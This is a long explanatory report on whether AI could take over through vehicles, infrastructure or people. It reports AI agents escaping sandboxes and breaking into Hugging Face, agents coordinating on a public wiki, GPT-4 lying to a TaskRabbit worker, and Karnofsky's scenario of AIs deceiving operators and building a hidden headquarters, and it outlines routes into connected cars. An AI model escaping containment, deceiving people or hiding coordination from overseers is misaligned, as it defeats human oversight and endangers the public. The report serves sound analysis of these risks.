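# AI Takeover Through Physical Systems: Vehicles, Aircraft, Infrastructure and the Limits of Software Without a Body

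## The fear of seized machines, and how software moves things

In an AI takeover, artificial intelligence systems gain lasting power over humanity against its will. This need not involve human extinction. Many people picture a revolt of machines, with cars that will not stop, aircraft that do not respond to their pilots and power grids held hostage. A related term, loss of control, describes AI systems operating outside anyone's control when regaining it is very difficult or impossible. Either could happen without any vehicle moving, and fatal vehicle faults do not necessarily lead to either one.

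Films began showing machines being taken over before the technology to do it existed. In *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), a spaceship's computer kills most of the crew with the ship's own equipment. In *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), an American defence computer uses nuclear missiles to blackmail its builders. In *The Terminator* (1984), a military network starts a nuclear war and then hunts the survivors with robots. Driverless lorries besiege a truck stop in *Maximum Overdrive* (1986), and remotely controlled cars pour through New York in *The Fate of the Furious* (2017). The last two are not stories about AI, since a comet brings the lorries to life and a human criminal controls the cars.

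People still bring up such images. In the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver, told the Associated Press about "Terminator", "where the robots came back and killed everybody". But his main worry was that self-driving trucks running day and night on Interstate 35 would take his job.

### What the polls measure

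The American motoring organisation AAA surveyed more than 1,000 US drivers in January 2025. F&I and Showroom's *Drivers Fear Driverless Tech* (2025) reports that 61% would be afraid to ride in a truly self-driving car, down from 66% a year earlier, while 26% were unsure and 13% would trust the car.

Pew Research Center's *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car* (2026) is a larger and more recent survey, conducted in February 2026 among 5,119 US adults. Of all respondents, 71% said they would be "not too" or "not at all" comfortable riding in a driverless car, and 7% said they would be extremely or very comfortable. Among the few who had ridden in one, 40% were extremely or very comfortable. Experience may reassure people, but those who were already comfortable were probably also more likely to take a ride.

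These answers could reflect a fear of crashes, of hackers or of rebellious machines, and the questions do not separate them. *New Polling Data Shows Overwhelming Support for Safeguards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), from Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, reports that 81% of respondents worry about sharing the road with driverless cars. The group campaigns for stricter rules, so its figures call for some caution. Still, 61% said that minimum government safety requirements would address their concerns, which suggests that most had ordinary road safety in mind rather than rebellious machines.

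Polls on control of AI are much more general. Verasight's *People worry AI could dominate humans* reports a summer 2025 survey of 1,509 US adults about various AI issues, in which 69% were at least somewhat concerned about "AI dominating humans". Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* found in September 2026 that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. The wording differs too much for the two figures to show a rise. In the Associated Press poll that the Los Angeles Times covered, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

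Pew Research Center has asked the same question for years, so its surveys are a better guide to the trend. The share of adults who feel more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023, and was 52% again in June 2026. Most of the rise therefore came well before the events that made AI escape front-page news. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, finds that when asked to choose, voters tend to pick economic disruption over AI falling out of human control as their bigger worry.

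None of these questions about control mentions a car, an aircraft or a power station. The polls show that many Americans distrust automated driving and that many worry about controlling AI. It remains unknown how many of them fear an AI that seizes machines.

### The intrusions of 2026

AI researchers and politicians became much more alarmed in the summer of 2026 because of a series of break-ins by AI agents. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision, using tools such as a web browser or a command line.

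In July OpenAI was testing a group of agents in a "sandbox", a test environment meant to have no internet connection. According to The Straits Times' *Are we losing control of AI?*, the agents exploited a flaw in another company's software, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI said the agents were looking for secret information they could use in their evaluation. Hugging Face said an autonomous agent system had driven the intrusion from beginning to end.

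Other companies then checked their own tests. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed that three of its models had hacked into three organisations, and Meta reported a similar case in early August. The Korea Times' *AI industry debate*, a reprint of an Associated Press story, notes that some observers pointed out that people had disabled some of the guardrails in the OpenAI and Anthropic cases. The episodes are therefore weaker evidence of how the same models behave in ordinary products. The disabled guardrails do less to excuse the failure of containment, since sandboxes exist so that researchers can test models under such conditions.

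The disclosures set off a public argument. In late July, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies signed a petition for a mechanism to slow development. On September 8, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left Anthropic, accused the company and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives, in posts that drew more than 170 million views within a week. Four days later, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for a slower pace. He warned that a swarm of agents more capable than those in the Hugging Face break-in could take over the entire internet within six to 12 months if capabilities kept accelerating without sufficient safeguards.

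That is one executive's conditional forecast, and neither The Straits Times nor the Associated Press reports a calculation behind it. Critics have long dismissed such warnings as marketing or as attempts to get favourable regulation. But Amodei has unusual access to these systems, and his forecast, unlike earlier warnings, starts from an actual event, the July break-in.

Press accounts of these incidents describe intrusions into servers, a database and the computer systems of the affected organisations. They do not report that an agent moved a vehicle, a valve or a circuit breaker. News coverage can't rule this out, but reporters would probably have mentioned a hijacked machine. The intrusions show that AI agents can break into computers nobody meant them to enter, but the evidence so far does not show agents operating machinery.

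*The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay by Amodei, describes a future AI with every interface available to a person working remotely, including the ability to give directions to humans and order materials. In an internet takeover of the kind the essay describes, the AI could threaten machinery only to the extent that the machinery accepts commands over the internet, directly or through another computer. It could also get physical work done without machinery by paying, persuading, deceiving or threatening people, which this report counts as acting through people.

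### From signal to motion

A program cannot exert force on its own. It produces signals, which actuators such as brakes, valves, motors and circuit breakers turn into physical motion or force. Equipment in which software reads sensors and drives actuators is called a cyber-physical system, and its parts are usually arranged in a control loop.

Automatic emergency braking is an everyday example. A radar or camera at the front of the car measures the distance to whatever is ahead and how fast the gap is closing. The controller, a small computer, divides the distance by the closing speed to estimate the time to collision. With a gap of 30 metres and a closing speed of 15 metres per second (54 km/h), that time is two seconds. Once it drops below a set threshold, the controller signals the brake unit, whose pump and valves press the brake pads against the discs. As the car slows, the system repeats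 the measurement and calculation many times a second until the danger has passed.

Software decides when a car brakes, but the tyres and the road largely determine how quickly it can stop. On a dry road, a car might slow by about 8 metres per second every second. Stopping from speed *v* at deceleration *a* takes a distance of *v*²/2*a*, so a car travelling at 15 metres per second needs 225/16, or about 14 metres. If the obstacle is stationary, the controller has to brake before the gap falls to 14 metres, which the car would cover in a little under one second at its initial speed. Better software would not shorten the stopping distance on the same tyres and road.

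The harm a program can do through an actuator depends on its actuator authority, which is how far, how fast and how forcefully the software is allowed to move the device. An emergency braking system has a lot of authority over the brakes and may have none over the steering. A lane-keeping system typically turns the wheel gently enough for the driver to overpower it. In an old car with a mechanical throttle cable and purely hydraulic brakes, software has no authority over either.

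An intruder who captures a controller gains the authority its designers gave it, and may gain more if software sets the limits on that authority. If the steering is gentle because the motor is weak, no command can make the motor stronger. But if code caps a powerful motor, an intruder who can rewrite the code can remove the cap. The intruder may not even need the controller, since a false sensor reading or a forged command to the brake unit can produce the same motion.

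### Four causes of the same event

Suppose a car on a motorway brakes hard although the road ahead is clear, and the car behind hits it. The crash could have at least four different causes, which public discussion often treats as one.

| Case | Why the car brakes | Whose purpose this serves |
|---|---|---|
| Malfunction | The camera software mistakes a shadow for an obstacle | Nobody's |
| Human hacker | A person breaks into the car's systems and sends the command | The hacker's |
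| AI misused by a person | A person tells an AI agent to find a way in and send the command | That person's |
| AI acting against everyone's instructions | An AI agent finds a way in and sends the command, though nobody asked for or permitted it | No human's |

The brake pads move identically in all four cases, so investigators may not be able to tell from the wreck alone which one occurred. The cases differ in what happens next. A malfunction may affect every car that runs the same software, but it does not respond to countermeasures, and a corrected program ends it. A hacker will look for another way in when the first one closes. Hackers also get tired, want things that others can offer or withhold, and risk arrest.

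An AI agent working for a person can attack more targets at once than the person could alone, but there is still someone to deter or bargain with. The third case has already happened to computer networks. In 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers, very likely from a Chinese state-sponsored group, had used its AI to attack about 30 companies and government agencies. Amodei's "swarm of millions or billions of fully automated armed drones" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2026) also fits this case, because he was discussing what hostile states might build, and such drones would be following orders.

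In the fourth case no human intends the attack, so arresting or paying somebody does not end it. Only this case could lead to an AI takeover as defined above. Americans seem to worry about it less. When Quinnipiac University asked which worried them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous agents.

The Hugging Face break-in is hard to classify. The Associated Press uses "goes rogue" for any action beyond the task an AI was asked to perform, which covers a great deal of harmless overreach. OpenAI's agents were trying to do well in an evaluation, as assigned, but they used means that nobody had authorised. That could be called a malfunction, since the system did not do what its makers intended, but a better test is probably whether the system adapts. Software that misreads a shadow does not look for another route when an engineer corrects it, whereas the agents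 found a way out of a closed sandbox. By that test the break-in belongs with the fourth case, although breaking into one company's data is very far from gaining lasting power over anyone.

### A rough ceiling on direct harm

To compare a hijacked car fleet with a hijacked chemical plant, it helps to have a common measure. The following inequality is this reference's own bookkeeping and does not come from the research literature:

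H ≤ N × h × T

H is the total direct harm, N is the number of machines the attacker or fault reaches, h is the most harm any one of them can do per unit of time, and T is the longest any of them runs before somebody or something stops it. No machine can do more harm than h × T, so H cannot exceed N × h × T.

In a hypothetical example, if an intruder takes control of 500 cars for ten minutes and each car can injure at most one person every five minutes, the cars can cause at most 1,000 injuries (500 × 0.2 × 10). Stopping them after one minute lowers that maximum to 100. The actual number would usually be far lower, because many of the cars would be parked or on empty roads. The maximum also falls if the cars wreck themselves. If each car can injure only one person before it is out of action, 500 cars can injure at most 500 people, however long the intruder keeps access.

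N depends mostly on how many machines share a network or a software flaw, and h mostly on actuator authority and what the machine handles, so a single plant full of toxic gas may do more harm than thousands of cars. T depends on how quickly people notice and can intervene. Sceptics who hold that software without a body can do little harm are in effect assuming that N or T will stay small. The reported value of N for the 2026 intrusions is zero.

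The ceiling leaves out knock-on effects, which can be larger than all the effects it includes. Opening a circuit breaker injures almost nobody at first, but people are hurt hours or days later, when water pumps, heating and hospital equipment have been without power for too long. The ceiling also leaves out harm that an AI system could cause by acting through people. The Korea Times lists routes to catastrophe that experts have proposed, including deploying weapons, identifying a lethal pathogen, manipulating governments into conflict, and disrupting food, energy and communications networks. An AI system could identify the pathogen or provoke the conflict without seizing any machines.

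## The argument that software without a body can do little harm

Sceptics of AI takeover often correctly point out that a program cannot exert force on its own. *Memetic Judo #2*, an online essay written to answer them, gives a typical version of their argument. On this view, a strong AI has few ways to affect the real world as long as nobody puts it inside robot bodies, and it would probably not turn against people while it depends on them to maintain its servers and power supply.

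That short statement runs several claims together. Written out in full, the argument has six premises:

1. A catastrophe requires large physical effects.
2. Software can have physical effects only through actuators or through people.
3. The actuators a hostile AI could reach are too few, too weak or too well guarded to cause a catastrophe.
4. People will not do enough on its behalf to cause one.
5. Humans can disconnect it at a bearable cost.
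6. It needs human labour to keep running.

The conclusion follows from premises 1 to 4. If a catastrophe needs large physical effects, and software can produce them only through actuators or people, then an AI that cannot make enough use of either cannot cause one. The other two premises are safeguards in case that reasoning fails. Disconnecting an AI would limit how long it could do harm with any machines or helpers it had gained, and its need for human labour would give it a reason not to destroy the people who keep it running.

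The argument has a logical gap because machines and people can work together. An AI can't reach a valve with no network connection until a technician, believing that the request comes from a manager, connects a modem to it. That small action is enough to expose a valve that was well guarded. Someone who assessed the machines and the people separately could find both harmless and miss the danger they pose together.

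### Cats, emus and the plug

Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), the text of a talk that the web developer Maciej Cegłowski gave in Zagreb, illustrates the argument with a story about Stephen Hawking. The physicist, who was almost completely paralysed, wants to get his cat into a carrier. He can study the cat and think of ways to persuade it, but if the cat does not want to go in, his far greater intelligence does not help him. Cegłowski anticipates the objection that Hawking's disability makes the example unfair. He replies that an AI would start out in the same position, on a server somewhere, and "would have to talk to people to get what it wants". Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) retold the story a decade later, in June.

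The example of Hawking and his cat is meant to show that people will not do enough on an AI's behalf. But people, unlike cats, can read letters and spend money, and Hawking could have asked one of his carers to put the cat in the carrier. He achieved a great deal while relying on other people's hands for almost everything.

Cegłowski has a better point when he suggests that a very different mind might understand people no better than people understand cats. That was a reasonable guess in 2016, but developers have since trained language models on huge amounts of human writing, and the models converse fluently, so the gap in understanding looks narrower than he expected.

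He also argues that a body would not help much. An Einstein strong enough to wrestle the cat would still get badly scratched, and in the 1930s Australian soldiers with machine guns failed to get rid of the emus that were damaging farms, because the birds scattered. Both examples involve overpowering creatures that resist, whereas an AI looking for help could ignore everyone who refused and work with the few who agreed.

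Elsewhere in the Idle Words talk, Cegłowski doubts that engineers could build a safe superintelligence when "we can't even build a secure webcam". If he is right about the webcam, it is harder to believe premise 3 of the sceptics' case, that the machines an AI might reach are well guarded.

Electronic Design's *Robots will not achieve world domination* (2014) reports five reasons that Timothy B. Lee, an American journalist, gave at Vox that year for not fearing a future ruled by machines. The first was that genuine intelligence takes more than computing power. Two others apply directly to software without a body: machines depend on people to maintain them, and power depends more on relationships than on intelligence. The point about relationships explains why a brilliant stranger often has little influence. People do large favours for those they know, owe or fear, and such ties usually take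 time to build.

Other writers go straight to premise 5. *Als AI écht de mens wil wieberen*, an extract from a 2023 book by the Dutch science journalist Bennie Mols, appeared under a headline saying that if AI really wants to get rid of humans, people can still pull the plug. The text relies more on AI's immaturity. Mols argues that before AI could threaten humanity, it would need a basic grasp of time, space and causality, and would have to connect its reasoning to perceiving and handling its surroundings. The need to handle things is less of an obstacle if people can do that for the AI.

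Joop's *De machine voorbij*, a Dutch opinion piece from the late summer of 2026, also ends with humans pulling the plug. It draws on the philosopher Maarten Coolen, who argued that people, unlike machines, can reflect on their own thinking. Even if that is true, it gives little reason to think machines are safe, since an emergency braking system can stop a car without reflecting on anything.

It may not always be possible to shut an agent down. In RTL Today's *Debate over potential dangers* (2026), Nicolas Papernot, a computer security researcher at the University of Toronto, describes a "kill switch" as the ability to interrupt an agent's action, which the person or organisation that deployed the agent can do. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, imagines a case in which this might fail. In Gulf News' *Worries about an AI internet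 takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026), his example is an agent that arranges to run on another company's hardware without the knowledge of whoever pays the bill.

Several sceptics quoted in the press in September 2026 made a different argument. In ERR News' *AI professor*, Meelis Kull, who teaches AI at the University of Tartu in Estonia, puts the present threat to civilisation "close to zero" because he thinks today's systems are not capable enough. He expects that a vastly more intelligent system would be very hard to control, and gives the example of one that is told to stop global warming and decides to shut down every oil platform in the world. He does not explain how a program would shut the platforms down, which is the step that a believer in the six premises would dispute.

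Gulf News also quotes Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, who said that the agents in the summer's break-ins "did exactly what they were trained to do" in sandboxes with very lax security. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security company SentinelOne who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, called the Hugging Face hack negligence. Both men deny that the agents had gone rogue, but neither claims that software is harmless until it has a body. If companies are this careless with sandboxes, the careful guarding that premises 3 and 5 require is less likely.

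### Deaths from attacks on data

Mass death and extinction are physical events, so premise 1 is trivially true of them. It is less obviously true of a takeover, since people might hand over lasting power without violence. But somebody or something would still have to enforce the new rulers' decisions, and enforcement is physical, so the premise holds in a broad sense.

An attacker could harm people just by stopping computers, without setting any machines in motion, because people depend on computers for so many services. No attack was involved in 2024 when a cybersecurity company sent out a faulty software update, which, according to Gulf News, grounded flights, knocked out some financial companies and news outlets, and disrupted hospitals and government offices.

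Hospitals provide the best evidence on whether purely digital attacks kill. Criminals have repeatedly hit them with ransomware, which encrypts files so that the attackers can demand payment for the key. Doctors then lose access to records, scans and laboratory results, and the hospital may have to send ambulances elsewhere. Patients are treated later and with less information, even if all the medical equipment still works as staff intend.

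In September 2020 ransomware crippled the University Hospital in Düsseldorf. An ambulance carrying a 78-year-old woman with an aortic aneurysm had to go to Wuppertal instead, about 30 kilometres away, which delayed her treatment by about an hour, and she died. Newspapers called hers the first death from ransomware. Prosecutors investigated it as a possible homicide but could not show that the delay had killed her, because she was so ill that she would probably have died anyway.

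In an earlier American case, Teiranni Kidd sued Springhill Medical Center in Alabama, where she had given birth in July 2019 during a ransomware attack. She claimed that the attack had cut off the display that nurses would normally have used to monitor her baby's heart rate, so staff missed signs that the umbilical cord was around the baby's neck. Her daughter was born with brain damage and died nine months later. The hospital denied fault.

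The link is firmer in London, where criminals hacked Synnovis, which runs blood tests for several hospitals, in June 2024. King's College Hospital said a year later that a patient had died unexpectedly during the disruption. The hospital's own investigation of the patient's care had found several contributing factors, including a long wait for a blood test result because of the attack.

It will probably always be hard to show that an attack caused a particular death, because the victims are usually very ill already. Statistics can avoid part of this problem. *Hacked to Pieces?* (2023), by Claire McGlave, Hannah Neprash and Sayeh Nikpay, estimates that ransomware killed between 42 and 67 patients on Medicare, the American public insurance scheme that mainly covers people over 65, from 2016 to 2021. The estimate is based on a rise in death rates among Medicare patients who were already in hospital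 when an attack began, since neither the attack nor the diversion of ambulances could have affected the illnesses they arrived with. The method cannot identify which patients the attacks killed, and it leaves out younger patients and people whose ambulances had to travel further.

That is roughly seven to 11 deaths a year, far from a catastrophe. But ransomware gangs want money. In Düsseldorf the criminals handed over the decryption key without payment once the police told them they had hit a hospital. An attacker who wanted people to die would not do that, and might strike many hospitals at once, leaving ambulances with nowhere to take patients. Past attacks on data show that such attacks can kill, but they are weak evidence of how many people a determined attacker could kill.

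### The comparison with a dictator

Premise 2 is nearly true by definition, and Cegłowski accepts it when he says that an AI would have to talk to people. The serious disagreement is over how much people would do in response.

*Memetic Judo #2* credits Karl von Wendt, a German novelist who writes about AI risk, with a short reply to this argument. If an AI could not change the world significantly without a body, neither could a human dictator, who cannot invade another country on his own. His muscles contribute almost nothing to an invasion, which thousands of people with tanks carry out on his spoken or written orders.

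This convincingly answers the claim that no body means no power, but it does not show that an AI could get into the dictator's position. People follow his orders partly because he already has a chain of command, a treasury that pays the troops, and followers who believe in his right to rule or benefit from it. They also obey out of fear. A soldier who would like to refuse an order usually obeys if he expects his comrades to obey and to punish him, and they expect the same of him. An unknown program has none of these advantages, so the soldier would probably ignore or report its order.

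A program could, however, borrow an institution's authority. In early 2024, human fraudsters used AI-generated fakes of the chief financial officer and other colleagues in a video call with an employee of the engineering company Arup in Hong Kong. The employee transferred about $25 million on their instructions. The deception ended when the employee checked with head office. Borrowed authority can set off a single drastic act, but it is a poor basis for lasting power, which requires people to keep obeying after they find out who is giving the orders.

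People might also give AI systems authority, in which case the systems would not need to deceive anyone. If a company's managers let an AI system assign work and approve payments, its instructions carry the company's authority, and staff would follow them for the same reasons they follow any other instructions at work. This possibility weakens the reply that a dictator has institutions and an AI has none, but only to the extent that organisations give their systems such powers and do not take them back.

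### Several hundred million remote workers

Holden Karnofsky, an American philanthropist and writer on AI, has made the most detailed case that AI systems' lack of bodies would not protect humanity. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on his blog Cold Takes in 2022, he assumes that AI systems want to attack humanity and that they cooperate with each other, and asks whether they could win.

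He also does without superintelligence. His AI system can do roughly what a skilled person working remotely can do, and its advantage comes from numbers. Training such a system takes far more computation than running one copy of it. Once training is over, the developer can use the same computers to run copies, and the number of copies follows from a simple division:

years of work = computation used in training ÷ computation needed to run one copy for a year

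If training an AI takes about 10³⁰ operations and running each copy takes about 10¹⁴ operations per second, the computing power used for training could run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 320 million years. It could instead run 320 million copies for a year. Karnofsky, using estimates by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, also arrives at several hundred million copies. He puts this at more than 1,000 times the workforce of Intel or Google, over 100 times the active and reserve personnel of the US armed forces, and 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more computers and run more copies.

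He uses a comparison to argue that AI systems' lack of bodies should not reassure anyone. Suppose another planet had a huge and fast-growing population of highly skilled people who were trying to bring down civilisation on Earth using only the internet. Governments would take that very seriously, he argues, and should take an equally large population of AI systems just as seriously.

A hostile group overseas has already hired physical helpers on a small scale. North Korean computer specialists took remote jobs at Western companies under false names and passed their wages to their government. They needed people in the United States to receive their work laptops and keep them switched on at an American address. Christina Chapman did this at her home in Arizona. According to American prosecutors, the scheme reached more than 300 US companies and brought in over $17 million before the authorities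 caught her. In 2025 a court sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison. The arrangement lasted about three years, but it relied on a local helper whom the police could find, and it produced money rather than anything close to power over the United States.

Karnofsky accepts that humans could switch off the servers and that this would hinder the AI systems. He expects the systems to respond by acquiring an "AI headquarters", property where they can run computers and build equipment without interference. Human allies might rent it for them, so that it would officially belong to people. Or the systems might deceive the company that runs them by pretending to work on its projects while using its servers for their own. With enough allies and weapons, they could eventually make the headquarters too dangerous to attack, as some small countries are.

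Karnofsky calls these details speculative, and the argument depends heavily on the assumption that the AI systems cooperate with one another. Several hundred million copies would oppose humans, rather than do the jobs people give them, only if most of them shared a goal and kept it hidden. Karnofsky assumes that even the systems humans rely on for protection would cooperate with the others. If they didn't, the defenders would also have large numbers of AI systems on their side.

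An incident in 2026 provides a little evidence about cooperation between AI agents. Gulf News reports that OpenAI found its agents using a public wiki as a shared message board, in an incident separate from the Hugging Face break-in. Misra attributes this to training that had rewarded the agents for communicating with each other. That explanation makes a secret common purpose less likely in this case, but it also means that ordinary training can produce agents that coordinate in places where their developers did not intend them to.

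The number of AI copies does not by itself determine how much they could do physically. Most of the work that the copies Karnofsky describes are good at happens on computers, and they would need robots or a lot of human labour to turn their earnings into factories and weapons. He expects companies to supply some of the robots by putting AI systems in charge of cars, drones and military equipment, because doing so is profitable.

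### What people have done for AI systems so far

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. An online supplement to the book, *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, answers the sceptics with examples of acting through people, such as crime bosses who have run their empires from prison.

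The crime boss is a good example of power without physical access, but he built his organisation before he went to prison. Like the dictator, he has subordinates who know him and know what happens to those who disobey.

Their examples involving real AI systems avoid this difficulty. When OpenAI withdrew a version of ChatGPT called GPT-4o in August 2025, large numbers of users demanded it back, which surprised some of the company's researchers. The model often flattered people, and many had become attached to it, though it had not campaigned for itself. OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days. The episode shows that a company may change its plans because users have grown fond of a program, but complaining online required very little of those users, and OpenAI still retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026.

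Yudkowsky and Soares also mention a storytelling event that language models planned and invited people to, and a nonexistent Halloween parade in Dublin in October 2024. A website had published an AI-assisted listing for the parade, and a large crowd turned up in the city centre. People will evidently go somewhere because of a text that no human checked. But walking into town on a free evening takes little effort, and nobody in the crowd had to take a risk or keep a secret.

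Experiments on persuasion provide more controlled evidence. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had about 2,200 Americans talk with GPT-4 about a conspiracy theory they believed, while GPT-4 used facts and arguments to try to change their minds. Their belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was still there two months later. This was striking because many psychologists had thought such beliefs almost immune to argument. However, GPT-4 was arguing for the truth, which may have made its task easier.

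Francesco Salvi and colleagues, in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), had 900 people debate either another person or the model on assigned topics. Some opponents received basic facts about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had these facts, it was more persuasive than the human opponents in 64% of the debates that had a clear winner. Without them, it was about as persuasive as people were. Both studies used models that are now several generations old, so they are more likely to understate than overstate what current systems can do. However, they measured whether people agreed with a statement, not whether they would act on an AI's behalf.

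Hiring is a more direct test, and the best-known example comes from OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4. During a safety evaluation, the model contacted a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people for odd jobs, to get help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. The model replied that it had a visual impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. Researchers later explained that a person had operated the browser for the model and helped it along, so the AI did not act alone, but the worker really did solve the puzzle after hearing a false excuse.

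People could help a hostile AI without joining a conspiracy, for example by solving a CAPTCHA for a few dollars, and different helpers would be useful for different things. *Memetic Judo #2* groups those who might cooperate by their reasons for doing so. The limits in the right-hand column below are inferences from how similar people who help human criminals tend to behave.

| Who might help | Why they would do it | What limits their help |
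|---|---|---|
| Workers who do not know they are working for an AI | Ordinary pay | They may stop once a task looks illegal or dangerous |
| People who believe the AI is harmless or on their side | Sympathy, or promises of reward | They may talk openly about it, or change their minds |
| Victims of blackmail or force | Fear | They have a strong reason to go to the police |
| People who want to cause mass harm | A shared aim | They are rare, and the police may already be watching them |

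Unwitting workers are probably the hardest case for the sceptic, because they can help without feeling loyalty or guilt. A large task can be split into many small ones that each look innocent. A courier who delivers a parcel does not usually know what it is for, and neither does the technician who installs a server.

An AI could also approach far more people than any human recruiter. Fraudsters already depend on contacting many people, because nearly everyone ignores their messages. Americans still reported losing $16.6 billion to internet crime in 2024, according to the FBI. But every approach also risks discovery. If an AI contacts 10,000 strangers, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of helping it and the same chance of alerting somebody able to stop it, its chance of finding at least one helper is about 63% (1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000). The chance of at least one alert is the same. With a million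 strangers, it could expect about 100 helpers and 100 alerts.

These rates are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. But the calculation shows that scale alone does not favour the AI and that much depends on how the authorities respond to warnings. Fraudsters can keep operating despite thousands of complaints because the police pursue few of them. An AI that recruited people for something much worse might escape notice for the same reason, as long as nobody realised that scattered reports of strange requests had a common source.

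The number of helpers an AI would need also matters. Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligent AI might need only "a couple of assistants with access to a biolab". If so, premise 4 offers almost no protection, since no society can rule out two people cooperating. Yudkowsky and Soares present this as plausible but offer no evidence for the figure in *If Anyone Builds It*.

In the early 1990s, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had thousands of devoted members, including trained scientists, as well as money and its own laboratories. Its efforts to make biological weapons failed. Its 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway, one of the busiest transport systems in the world, killed more than a dozen people and injured thousands. Loyal helpers with good equipment were not enough to cause a catastrophe. A sceptic can take this as evidence that such plans fail because of practical difficulties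 that no remote adviser could remove. But Aum's scientists also made serious technical mistakes, which a sufficiently capable AI might have corrected.

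## Road vehicles under hostile control

Premise 3 of the sceptics' argument is that the machines a hostile AI could reach are too few, too weak or too well guarded to cause a catastrophe. Cars are an obvious test of this premise because they weigh more than a tonne, move among people and increasingly have internet connections. In *Cyber-physical risks of hacked Internet-connected vehicles* (2019), Vivek, Yanni and colleagues put the number of connected vehicles on American roads at over 40 million.

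An attacker who controlled many self-driving cars could disable them to create traffic jams or instruct them to collide, according to *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the research organisation RAND. Stopping cars takes much less control than crashing them, and large numbers of robotaxis have already stopped by accident. Nobody is publicly known to have crashed a fleet on purpose.

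### From the mobile network to the brakes

A connected car contains a modem much like the one in a phone. The manufacturer can collect data through it, and the owner can use it to unlock the doors from an app. The modem usually connects to the entertainment system, and both connect to a gateway, a small computer that passes messages between the car's networks and should block unnecessary ones.

Behind the gateway, an internal network links dozens of small computers that run the engine, steering, brakes and airbags. Most cars use a type called CAN, which dates from the 1980s. Every computer on a CAN wire receives every message, and a basic message has a label for its content but no proof of who sent it. A steering computer therefore cannot distinguish the parking assistant's command to turn the wheel from an intruder's imitation. Some newer cars add cryptographic codes to important messages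 so that the receiving computer can check who sent them.

The steering motor and the brake unit are at the end of the chain. In most cars the driver still has a mechanical connection to the steering and a hydraulic one to the brakes. A few recent models steer by wire, with no mechanical connection between the steering wheel and the road wheels.

How far a distant party can get depends on the type of car.

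| Vehicle | What the company can send from a distance | What an intruder could gain | Who could resist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary connected car | Door, alarm and navigation commands | Little control over driving, unless the gateway has a flaw | The driver |
| Car with remote software updates | New software, in some models for the steering and brakes too | Any movement that the motors and valves can produce | The driver, if the mechanical connections are strong enough |
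| Robotaxi | New software, destinations, and advice on difficult situations | Full control of driving, if the intruder can replace the driving software | Often nobody, apart from a passenger with a stop button |

Manufacturers digitally sign each update with a secret key, and the car installs only software with a valid signature. This should stop an outsider who doesn't have the key. But someone who obtained the key, or who slipped malicious code into an update before the company signed it, would not need to break through the gateway, because the gateway lets updates through.

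### The Jeep recall and the rules that followed

In July 2015 two security researchers, Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek, took control of a Jeep Cherokee from about 10 miles away while Andy Greenberg, a *Wired* journalist who had agreed to the experiment, drove it on a motorway in St. Louis. They got in through the entertainment system's mobile connection and from there reached the car's internal network. They switched on the wipers and then disabled the accelerator, so the Jeep slowed to a crawl in fast traffic. Later, in a car park, they disabled the brakes and the Jeep rolled into a ditch. They could also turn the steering wheel, but only at low speed in reverse.

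Fiat Chrysler recalled about 1.4 million vehicles. Owners could install the corrected software from a USB stick, and the mobile operator blocked the route the researchers had used. The demonstration involved one car, but hundreds of thousands of others had the same flaw, so how many cars an attacker could reach depended on how many shared the software.

The restriction to low speeds gave less protection than it seemed to, because it came largely from software. The steering computer ignored certain commands when the car was moving fast. In 2016 Miller and Valasek got around the restriction, although this time they used a laptop plugged into the car.

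Since then, regulators have written rules for vehicle software. Under UN Regulation 155, a manufacturer must show that it has a system for finding and managing cybersecurity risks and for monitoring its cars for attacks after it sells them. UN Regulation 156 requires manufacturers to protect software updates from tampering, keep records of which software each type of car runs, and make sure that a failed update leaves the car in a safe state. Both regulations have applied to all new cars in the European Union since July 2024. The United States applies neither, though many manufacturers sell similar designs there and in Europe.

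The American government has focused on where the technology comes from. A Commerce Department rule of January 2025 bars the sale of new passenger cars whose connectivity or automated-driving software comes from companies with ties to China or Russia. The software ban starts with model year 2027, and a similar ban on connectivity hardware follows with model year 2030. The rule makes it harder for the Chinese and Russian governments to plant hostile code in American cars, but it would do little against an AI agent that broke into an American manufacturer's update servers.

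Manufacturers can now fix a security flaw in millions of cars within days by sending a remote update. In 2015, each vulnerable Jeep stayed vulnerable until its owner or a dealer installed the fix, or the mobile operator intervened. However, the same update channel could also deliver malicious code to all of a manufacturer's connected cars.

### What a robotaxi's remote staff can command

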